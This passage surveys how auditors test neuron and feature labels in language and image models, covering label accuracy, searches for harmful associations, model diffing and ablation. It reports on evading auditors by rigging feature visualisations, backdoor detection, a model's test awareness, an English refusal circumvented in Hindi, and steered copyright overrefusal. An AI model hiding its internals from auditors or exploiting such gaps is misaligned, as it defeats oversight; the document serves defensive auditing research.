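A passage chosen at random is rarely related to a neuron's subject. A model needs only a rough idea of what the neuron responds to in order to tell a passage about doses of ibuprofen from one about a football match. The mistaken label "the word 'stop'" would score almost 100% on such a test. A harder test would use near misses, such as "bus stop" for that neuron or a recipe calling for 5 ml of vanilla for a neuron labelled "doses of medicine".

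A detector with 95% accuracy can still raise many false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the detector is wrong on 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. That share would be higher if most of the detector's errors were missed passages, so an auditor needs the error rates for active and inactive passages separately.

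The simulation result is more informative. Ablating a neuron makes the model worse at predicting text. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had simulated from the neuron's description, then measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the most that the procedure could repair. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.008, the simulated activations would lower it by about 0.006.

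Unlike correlation, a test like this penalises errors in proportion to how much they worsen the model's performance. A description that is wrong only about activations that matter little will rightly score well. But because the score is an average, leaving out harmful behaviour that occurs on one passage in a million barely lowers it.

In the synthesis test, the model wrote text that produced stronger activations than any found in a very large corpus, which is strong evidence that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons. An auditor would also want to know how many of the attempts worked. Given only the description "the word 'stop'", a model might write ten sentences, and one containing "don't stop" might set a record while the other nine failed to activate the neuron.

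### The same neuron in different datasets

A label can also be right for one collection of text and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were mostly about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. An inspector who used only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently without seeing the other two patterns.

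To see how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top exemplars or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top exemplars for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

They also tried random directions, each of which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets, about the same rate as for neurons. Finding a clear pattern in a unit's exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the unit is a natural part of the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so a direction that picks out one sentence about songs will tend to pick out others, whatever the direction represents. Each dataset also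 occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out different clusters in each. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, as one found 23 in 40 sets while another found 40 in 25.

The study is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its wording suggests, because its "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, which correspond to the residual stream. As Linsefors argues, there are good reasons to expect concepts to mix more in the residual stream than in MLP neurons.

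Newer methods partly address the objection by using larger and more varied corpora, and agents that write their own test sentences. But even with a bigger corpus, a label may not hold for other kinds of text. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a learned feature for refusing requests, and the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation.

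In a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters asks which texts the results depend on and lists several kinds that would make a harder test, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, and "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely. These suit an audit because failures in use often begin with unusual inputs.

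### Synthetic pictures that mislead

Feature visualisation, which OpenAI used on CLIP, has further problems. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the owner of a network can make the pictures show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that could tell photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation. A feather unit still responded to photographs as before, but when the input was synthetic, the circuit passed on the activation of a doughnut unit instead, so anyone who visualised the feather unit would see doughnuts.

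The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. They concluded that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for an auditor who didn't train the model.

Most developers have no reason to tamper with their networks in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made synthetic pictures for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If the picture for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were no more similar to those from cat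 photographs than the activations from photographs of other classes were; the similarity rose only in the final third.

The paper also proves a general limit on feature visualisation, which looks for the input that maximises a unit's activation. Knowing where a function has its maximum reveals very little about its value anywhere else. For an arbitrary neural network, even knowing both the maximum and the minimum doesn't guarantee that an inspector can tell which of the two an ordinary input's activation is closer to. An inspector can do better only by already knowing a lot about the function.

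Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these synthetic pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a label. The CLIP labels are fairly safe from this criticism because OpenAI's team also used real photographs and printed words. Most of the newer labelling methods avoid synthetic pictures. But the mathematical point still applies to labels based only on top exemplars, and to text that an agent has written to activate a neuron as strongly as possible.

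Better labelling does not protect against tampering. Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated natural exemplars too. An auditor who suspects a developer of hiding something can't rely on exemplars or visualisations the developer supplied.

### Labels that miss what a neuron does

Huang and colleagues applied their activation-swapping test to groups of neurons to see whether labels identify neurons the model uses. For tasks that depended on concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they swapped the activations of the neurons GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the concept, and counted how often the answer changed to match the swapped-in activations.

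On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 had picked did no better than neurons chosen at random, though those labelled as responding to numbers were an exception. The effect was much larger when the researchers instead ranked neurons by how closely their real activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. Groups of neurons therefore did affect the answers, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

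The repair test in Tigges and colleagues partly checks whether labels are right, since descriptions that repair most of the damage must capture something the model uses. It doesn't show that a flagged neuron causes any particular behaviour, which requires a separate experiment on that neuron.

A label may also describe a neuron's inputs correctly but leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. In either case, the label "full stops" would score highly on simulation, detection and synthesis. An accurate description of the inputs to Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would also score highly on all three, even if it never mentioned John.

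Better models don't automatically fix loose wording either. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A vague label is hard to refute because a generous reader can count almost anything as a success. Before testing one, an auditor should rewrite it so that two people would agree on which texts it covers.

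### Checks before acting on a label

These checks take too long to run on every neuron, but they are feasible for the units an auditor intends to act on:

1. Test the label on text that nobody used to write or select it, and include moderate activations as well as extreme ones. If the sample contains extra top exemplars, correct for how rare they are before calculating a score.
2. Collect texts that fit the label, including near misses, and measure how many activate the unit. If all 20 of 20 do, the true share could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. With 100 out of 100, the lower limit is 97%.
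3. Collect texts that activate the unit and see how many fit the label. This is the check most likely to reveal an unwanted association that the label leaves out.
4. Repeat both measurements on text from the intended use and on the unusual kinds of input that testingthewaters lists.
5. Compare the results with those for a label taken from another unit. It is also worth asking, as testingthewaters suggests, whether the label improves predictions of the model's behaviour compared with simply reading the prompt.

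An auditor should also look for a harmless label that fits the same evidence. Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. When it translates "the doctor" into Spanish, one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. The labels "doctor" and "male" would score identically on this text, but only "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from a profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would show which label is right. An auditor who didn't test them might try to fix a bias that the neuron doesn't have.

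The checks above concern units that someone has already decided to examine. An auditor could estimate what a search of the labels will miss by running the third check on a random sample of units whose labels look harmless. If 5 of 100 such units responded to something worrying, a network with 450,000 neurons would probably have thousands more like them.

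## Searching thousands of labels for unwanted associations

Properly checking the labels of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take too long, so an auditor needs a short list. The simplest way to get one is to search the labels for something worrying, such as a racial stereotype. This works only if somebody thinks of the stereotype and the labels mention it. Other methods compare units with what the task requires, with each other, or with an earlier version of the model, and can find problems that nobody had named. If harmful units are rare, though, most of the units any of these methods returns will be harmless.

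### Keywords and similar meanings

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's labels to check a privacy measure. Some developers blur the faces in training images so that their models learn less about individual people. The researchers labelled units in 12 image classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, and the same units in classifiers trained on the ordinary version. They searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected every match by hand.

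They found 213 neurons for human faces in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred images, so blurring reduced the number by only a third. Several of the 142 responded more to women's faces or to Asian faces than to others. None of the five search keywords referred to sex or ethnicity. The search only had to find the face neurons, and their exemplars then showed these narrower associations.

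The same search would miss a face neuron labelled "people", "smiles" or "similar color patterns", a vague label that MILAN sometimes produces. Adding "people" to the keywords would catch more face neurons but also return neurons for crowds and clothing. The comparison between the two sets of models is more reliable than either count, because if the search misses the same share of face neurons in both, the fall of a third is correct even though both totals are too low.

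An embedding search looks for similar meanings instead of matching words. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, begin by cropping each exemplar to the part that matters to the neuron. A model such as CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. The same model turns the inspector's query into a vector, and each neuron gets a score:

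score = cos(query, neuron) − cos(empty query, neuron)

Here cos is cosine similarity. The second term removes the similarity that a neuron would have to any text. Suppose one neuron has a similarity of 0.32 to "watermark" and 0.29 to an empty query, while another has 0.30 and 0.20. The second neuron ranks higher, with a score of 0.10 against 0.03.

Dreyer and colleagues searched an ImageNet classifier's neurons for "person" and found, among others, one for hijabs and another for dark skin. A keyword search for "person" would have missed both if their labels had read "hijab" and "dark skin". The method compares the query with the average of each neuron's exemplars, so a badly worded label can't make it miss a neuron either. But if half of a neuron's exemplars show nurses and half show bicycles, their average may not be very close to either query, and the search could miss the neuron. Dreyer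 and colleagues report that polysemantic neurons can get low scores.

### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, too many to inspect individually, so they searched mainly with prompts. They gave the model a sentence about a subject, looked at the features that activated most strongly, and used automatic labels to judge each one quickly. The strongest features often concerned punctuation or grammar. To filter these out, they kept only features that were active on every prompt in a set and dropped any that were also active on a "negative" prompt about something else.

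Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, built a toolkit of labelled safety features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba. They used a more systematic version of the same idea. For each query about a sensitive subject, a language model writes a second version that leaves the subject out and changes as little else as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector has 100 such pairs about weapons:

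| | Weapons queries that activate it | Rewritten queries that activate it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 12 | 1 | 92% | 12% |
| Feature B | 90 | 80 | 53% | 90% |

Precision is the share of a feature's activating queries that are about weapons, and recall is the share of weapons queries that activate the feature. The filter requires high precision but allows low recall, so it keeps feature A and drops feature B. Feature A might respond only to explosives, which would explain why most weapons queries don't activate it. Feature B seems to respond to something that nearly all the queries have in common.

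The finished toolkit covers 2,059 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. Their labels are rough, with simulation scores averaging about 0.3. The number of features found also depended heavily on how many the SAE could use at once. For the MLP output of one layer, Weng and colleagues found 1,160 safety-related features when the limit was 200, 264 when it was 1,000, and none when it was 2,000. The language model was the same each time, so finding none may reflect the SAE's settings rather than the absence of a problem.

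Even a well-chosen list of features can miss a case. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the web addresses of 20 pornographic sites and watched three features that usually tracked its answers. The model confidently classed OnlyFans as an adult site, but the three features were barely active. In another test, the model refused a request involding child sexual exploitation in English but gave a harmful reply to the same request in Hindi. Several relevant features were much weaker in Hindi, and one fell from 0.62 to zero. An inspector who had tested those features only in English would have had no warning of the failure in Hindi.

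### What the search of Claude 3 Sonnet found

Templeton and colleagues found features for racism, gender bias in professions, flattery, security holes in code, scam emails and the production of biological weapons. Other features had labels such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness". Someone who read only these labels might conclude that the model was plotting something.

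The exemplars are much more ordinary than their labels. Those for "treacherous turns" include one company taking over another, an online platform that introduces ads once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who doesn't have to keep a promise. Those for "biding time" include film dialogue about waiting for revenge.

Templeton and colleagues warn that the mere existence of such features shouldn't change how dangerous we think a model is. The training data surely contained many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so a model that learned to predict this text would probably represent those concepts. The researchers think a more interesting question is when the features activate.

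The researchers tried this with questions about Claude itself, such as "How are you doing?", and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, being trapped, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. These are weak evidence of anything sinister because, as the researchers point out, the model might use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

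The search could also miss concepts that the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rarer concepts were less likely to have their own feature. About 65% of that SAE's features counted as dead because they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. A concept that occurred once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own feature. For one that occurred once in a billion, the researchers would expect to need about a billion live features. An auditor looking for an obscure poison could therefore find no feature for it even though the model knew how to make it.

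A post titled *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Weaker activations also matter in searches for bias, because a feature's strongest activations may come from racist rants while its weaker ones may correspond to subtler discrimination that the label doesn't mention.

### Starting from a bad answer

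An inspector who doesn't know which concept to search for can start from a reply that is clearly wrong. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't do that. The researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget things.

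Looking at the most active features can be misleading, because many of them have little effect on the answer. A better ranking uses *attribution*, a quick estimate of each feature's effect:

attribution = activation × sensitivity

A feature's sensitivity is how much a small increase in its activation would change the model's preference for one answer over another. A feature with an activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.3 has an attribution of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Another with an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.1, even though it is more active.

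Templeton and colleagues ranked features by activation and by attribution on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers helped produce the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. The researchers then ablated every active feature to find the ten with the largest effects. Eight of these were in the top ten by attribution, and three were in the top ten by activation. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Attribution also needs an answer to work from, so it won't help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed.

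### Comparing the units with what the task needs

For a narrow task, an inspector can list the concepts a good model ought to use. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and "other". They took some of the valid concepts from dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). They also listed spurious cues that earlier studies had reported, including hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin.

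The method gives each neuron two scores, one for its closest match on the valid list and one for its closest match on the spurious list. It also estimates how much the neuron contributes to the network's predictions. An important neuron that matches only the spurious list is clearly suspect. A person needs to inspect any important neuron that matches neither list.

This last group can reveal problems that nobody listed in advance. In an ImageNet classifier, neurons that contributed to the answer "ox" but matched none of the prepared labels responded to palm trees and watermarks. The method can still miss a neuron that matches a valid concept and also responds to something harmful. The results also depend on the quality of the embedding model, so Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions for the medical audit.

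A search of the skin-cancer network found neurons for measurement scale bars (neuron 403), blue plasters (neuron 508) and red skin (neuron 272). The network relied strongly on plasters and red skin for the answer "other", and relied on scale bars slightly more for melanoma than for "other". The reliance on plasters could be dangerous, because a plaster beside a melanoma might push the network towards calling the melanoma harmless.

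The researchers then removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. Accuracy on clean images of melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the network remained very sensitive to the artefacts. When they added a red tint to images of other lesions, accuracy still fell by more than 20%, so the remaining neurons in that layer must have carried enough information about redness to change the answer. Only retraining on altered images greatly reduced this sensitivity.

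The direction of that error is odd, because if red skin counts towards "other", extra redness should make those lesions easier to classify. A tint added by computer may affect the network differently from naturally red skin, but an auditor who relied on the neuron's label and apparent role would still have made the wrong prediction. The search did find a real weakness that testing on clean images would have missed.

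### Units unlike the others

An inspector can also search without a list of concepts, by looking for units that resemble nothing else in the network. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) explores outliers of this kind. An inspector could do something similar with the vectors from SemanticLens, starting with the neurons that are furthest from their closest neighbour. In a network for skin lesions, a neuron for rulers might stand out among hundreds for spots and borders.

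A search for unusual neurons may flag harmless ones and miss serious flaws. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. According to MILAN's labels, 300 of the 1,024 units they examined responded to text. With so many, a typical text neuron would have plenty of close neighbours and so wouldn't look unusual. A neuron that links a nationality with crime might also be hard to pick out among dozens of harmless neurons for nationalities.

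### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers usually turn a base model into a product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. An auditor who trusts the base model can focus on what the extra training changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to how programmers review the changes to software instead of rereading all the code.

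Fine-tuning normally changes a network's weights but leaves its neurons in the same positions, so the inspector can run the same texts through the model from before and after fine-tuning and list the neurons whose activations changed most. This doesn't work for models trained separately, because neuron 500 in one doesn't generally correspond to neuron 500 in the other.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes two ways to compare learned features between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The simpler way is to train an SAE on the difference between the two versions' activations. If the base model's activations on a token are (2, 5, 1) and the fine-tuned model's are (2, 5, 4), the difference is (0, 0, 3). Subtracting removes everything the versions share.

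The other way uses a *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features to rebuild the activations of both models. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>, and the lengths of these directions show how much it contributes to each:

share of A = |*d*<sub>A</sub>| / (|*d*<sub>A</sub>| + |*d*<sub>B</sub>|)

A share of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, while a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a common penalty on active features can make a shared feature appear to belong to one model. A crosscoder can also miss real differences between the models, because features that help rebuild both models reduce the training loss more, and it tends to learn those first.

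To counter this tendency, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of a crosscoder's 131,072 features (6,554) for each model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false alarms. They argue that this trade-off is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. On real models, most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers used labels to pick out the potentially worrying ones, then tested those by steering.

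One comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. It revealed a feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted material, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. When they raised the feature's activation, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is good evidence that comparing models can reveal differences nobody was looking for. But the researchers first had to notice something interesting in the labels, so they might have missed a badly labelled feature.

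The results also varied between training runs. All five crosscoders comparing Llama and Qwen found a broad feature in Qwen for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but only two or three found narrower ones on subjects such as Taiwan. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a feature, an auditor needs four runs to bring the chance of missing it below 10%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty in preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, although this should be easier than comparing unrelated models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) similarly describes existing crosscoders as too insensitive to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning can make. The method has still had some practical use. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training,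 and that Bricken and two colleagues had earlier applied the approach to planted backdoors.

This kind of comparison can't show that the base model is free of unwanted associations, because if both versions associate a nationality with terrorism to the same degree, the difference between them will be zero.

### How many false alarms to expect

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of these neurons matter, and that a search finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

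real finds: 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms: 0.01 × 458,732 ≈ 4,587

The search returns about 4,600 neurons, of which 16 are true matches. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need nearly ten weeks of full-time work. Running Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent on the same list would cost between $1,800 and $7,800, if each neuron cost as much as they reported for an SAE feature.

Now suppose that a second test catches 90% of the real neurons on the list and wrongly passes 1% of the others:

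| | Neurons left | Real ones among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 458,752 | 20 | 0.004% |
| After the search | about 4,600 | 16 | 0.35% |
| After the second test | about 60 | about 14 | 24% |

The list is now short enough for careful experiments, although it has lost about six of the 20 neurons that matter. Getting an equally good list from a single search would be extremely difficult, because for even half of the flagged neurons to matter, the search could wrongly flag only about one in 29,000 harmless neurons.

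The length of the first list is almost no evidence that the model has a problem. With the same false-alarm rate, a model with no harmful neurons would produce a list of 4,588 instead of 4,603. After the second test, its list would have 46 entries instead of 60. That difference is clearer evidence, but confirming a problem would still require looking at the neurons themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests rely on the same labels, a misleading label may well cause errors in both. If the second test wrongly passed 20% of the harmless neurons on the list instead of 1%, about 930 neurons would remain, and only 1.5% of them would be true positives. A test that changes a neuron's activation and measures the effect on the output relies on different evidence, so it is less likely to repeat the search's errors.

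## Testing whether a flagged unit changes what the model does

A network can have a unit for a stereotype and hardly use it, so an auditor can't tell from a flagged unit's label whether it matters. The auditor has to change the unit's activation, or the input, and see whether the output changes. Researchers running such experiments have found clearly labelled units with almost no influence. They have also found that the usual experiment can make an important unit look unimportant.

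### Ablation, steering and test inputs

An experimenter can use ablation to measure a unit's effect as the average change in the model's loss:

effect = average of (loss with the mean in place of the activation − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 on each of four texts, and ablation raises it to 2.8 on one of them. The average effect is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, although the loss on the other three texts didn't change. An auditor worried about a specific output can measure the change in that output's score instead of the change in loss.

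Steering can reveal an effect that ablation misses. A neuron that responds only to a backdoor's trigger is inactive on ordinary text, so ablating it there changes nothing, but raising its activation may cause the hidden behaviour.

The auditor can also build inputs that contain the suspected cue, along with matching inputs that don't. This shows whether the cue changes the output, but not which unit is responsible. Combining it with ablation can show both. In this invented example, an auditor adds a watermark to 1,000 photographs:

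| | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intact | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Watermark neuron ablated | 89% | 80% | 9 points |

The fall is 21 points smaller without the neuron, so the neuron seems to account for most of the problem. OpenAI's results on typographic attacks did not include this second row, the test without the neuron.

The three claims behind a prediction need different tests. Ablation and steering test whether the unit changes what the model does. Recording the unit's activation on the new inputs tests whether it responds to them. Harm depends on what users will send, so the auditor can test it only with inputs that resemble real use.

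### Selective neurons and important neurons

It is natural to assume that a neuron with a very clear label does an important job. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>other</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>other</sub>)

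*μ*<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>other</sub> is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8.

The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In an ImageNet classifier, highly selective neurons were no more important than the others.

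In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only about 0.06 points.

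For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. With 365 classes, some large drops are likely by chance, but the affected classes also matched what the neurons detected. For example, removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Removing the ten most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

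Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's overall importance, but found that it predicts fairly well how much removing the neuron hurts accuracy on individual classes. So the two studies are compatible, and an auditor should measure a flagged neuron's effect on the inputs its label covers. A neuron that links a nationality with crime might look harmless in an average over ordinary text, where the nationality seldom comes up.

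Later work tested whether networks need selective neurons at all. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single neurons can't answer this, because it shows only what a finished network relies on. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes makes them worse. This is a good reason not to assume that selective neurons explain how networks work in general. It matters less to an auditor, who wants to know whether one finished network uses a particular neuron.

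The wording of a neuron's label may indicate how important the neuron is. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to label every neuron in an ImageNet classifier, then deleted the neurons in different orders. Compared with random deletion, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions, such as those describing colours or positions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose labels combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes. These results are averages over all of ImageNet, so they may hide damage to single classes.

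In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten neurons in the CLIP layer that OpenAI had inspected. Their selectivity scores, calculated with a different formula, were all very close to the maximum of 1, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them. Bocini therefore also measured how far CLIP's output vector moved when each neuron was ablated or had its activation doubled. A shift in the vector is evidence that the neuron has influence, but it may not change CLIP's answer.

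### True-or-false neurons in language models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a similar warning about labels based on a neuron's output weights. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. Before running any experiments, they listed the neurons and other directions in the weights that promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "false" and "lie".

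Only one or two units in each model reliably supported the correct answer, and these accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect. Other units with equally suggestive labels had no measurable effect or pushed the model towards the wrong answer. From the labels alone, an inspector would have found dozens of apparent truth neurons without knowing which ones affected the answer.

### When other components compensate

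A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a unit is unimportant, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss (*self-repair*). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers that normally suppress the model's top answer suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

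Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with how far the logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

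Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before predicting the next word, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30% of the repair they saw. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally cancel earlier outputs, and these sets differed between prompts.

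Ahmad and colleagues argue that the other components don't react to damage at all. In their true-or-false task, most of the units that seemed to compensate had been working against the main truth neurons all along. When the experimenters weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened in proportion. They describe a unit's contribution to the correct answer as a straight line:

*E* = *own* + *γλ*

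The number *λ* measures how much of the main neuron's normal signal remains. It is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the neuron has the activation it would have on the opposite statement. A negative *γ* means that the unit opposes the main neuron. If *own* is 0.1 and *γ* is −0.3, the unit contributes −0.2 in the untouched model and 0.1 when the signal is gone. Measuring the unit only after the ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on.

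Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. The lines also predicted the units' contributions fairly well at values of *λ* that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. However, all the chat models did one task with a one-word answer, so the rule may not hold for longer replies.

The same approach shows what can go wrong with the choice of replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the midpoint is 4. For a replacement value *v*:

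*λ* = (*v* − 4) / 2

Replacing the activation with 4 gives *λ* = 0 and removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives *λ* = −2, which doesn't remove the signal but pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. Using the dataset average avoids this on average but not for every pair. The results can also depend on the network, since Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with averages in their CIFAR-10 networks. The safest replacement for an auditor to use is probably the unit's activation on a matching input without the cue.

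*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the repair after ablating ten attention heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from heads that stopped suppressing the answer and 0.51 from other components that contributed more. It isn't clear how much of the repair in other tasks comes from reduced suppression.

An auditor can look for backups by ablating twice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing one set of components and then checking which others have become more important. If removing either a flagged neuron or a second neuron alone has no effect, but removing both does, the two were probably doing the same job. Testing every pair among 450,000 neurons would take about 100 billion experiments, so the method is practical only for a short list.

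### Predicting CLIP's mistakes from its neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* is the best example of inspection leading to confirmed predictions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied ViT-B-32, a 12-layer transformer version of CLIP. Its neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, and ablating a single neuron reveals little because many neurons encode the same concept.

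They therefore measured what they call a neuron's *second-order effect*, its contribution to the output by way of the later attention heads. CLIP splits an image into patches, and each head decides how much attention to give each patch. The effect is a sum over all later heads and all patches:

second-order effect = sum of (*p* × *a*) × (*P W w*)

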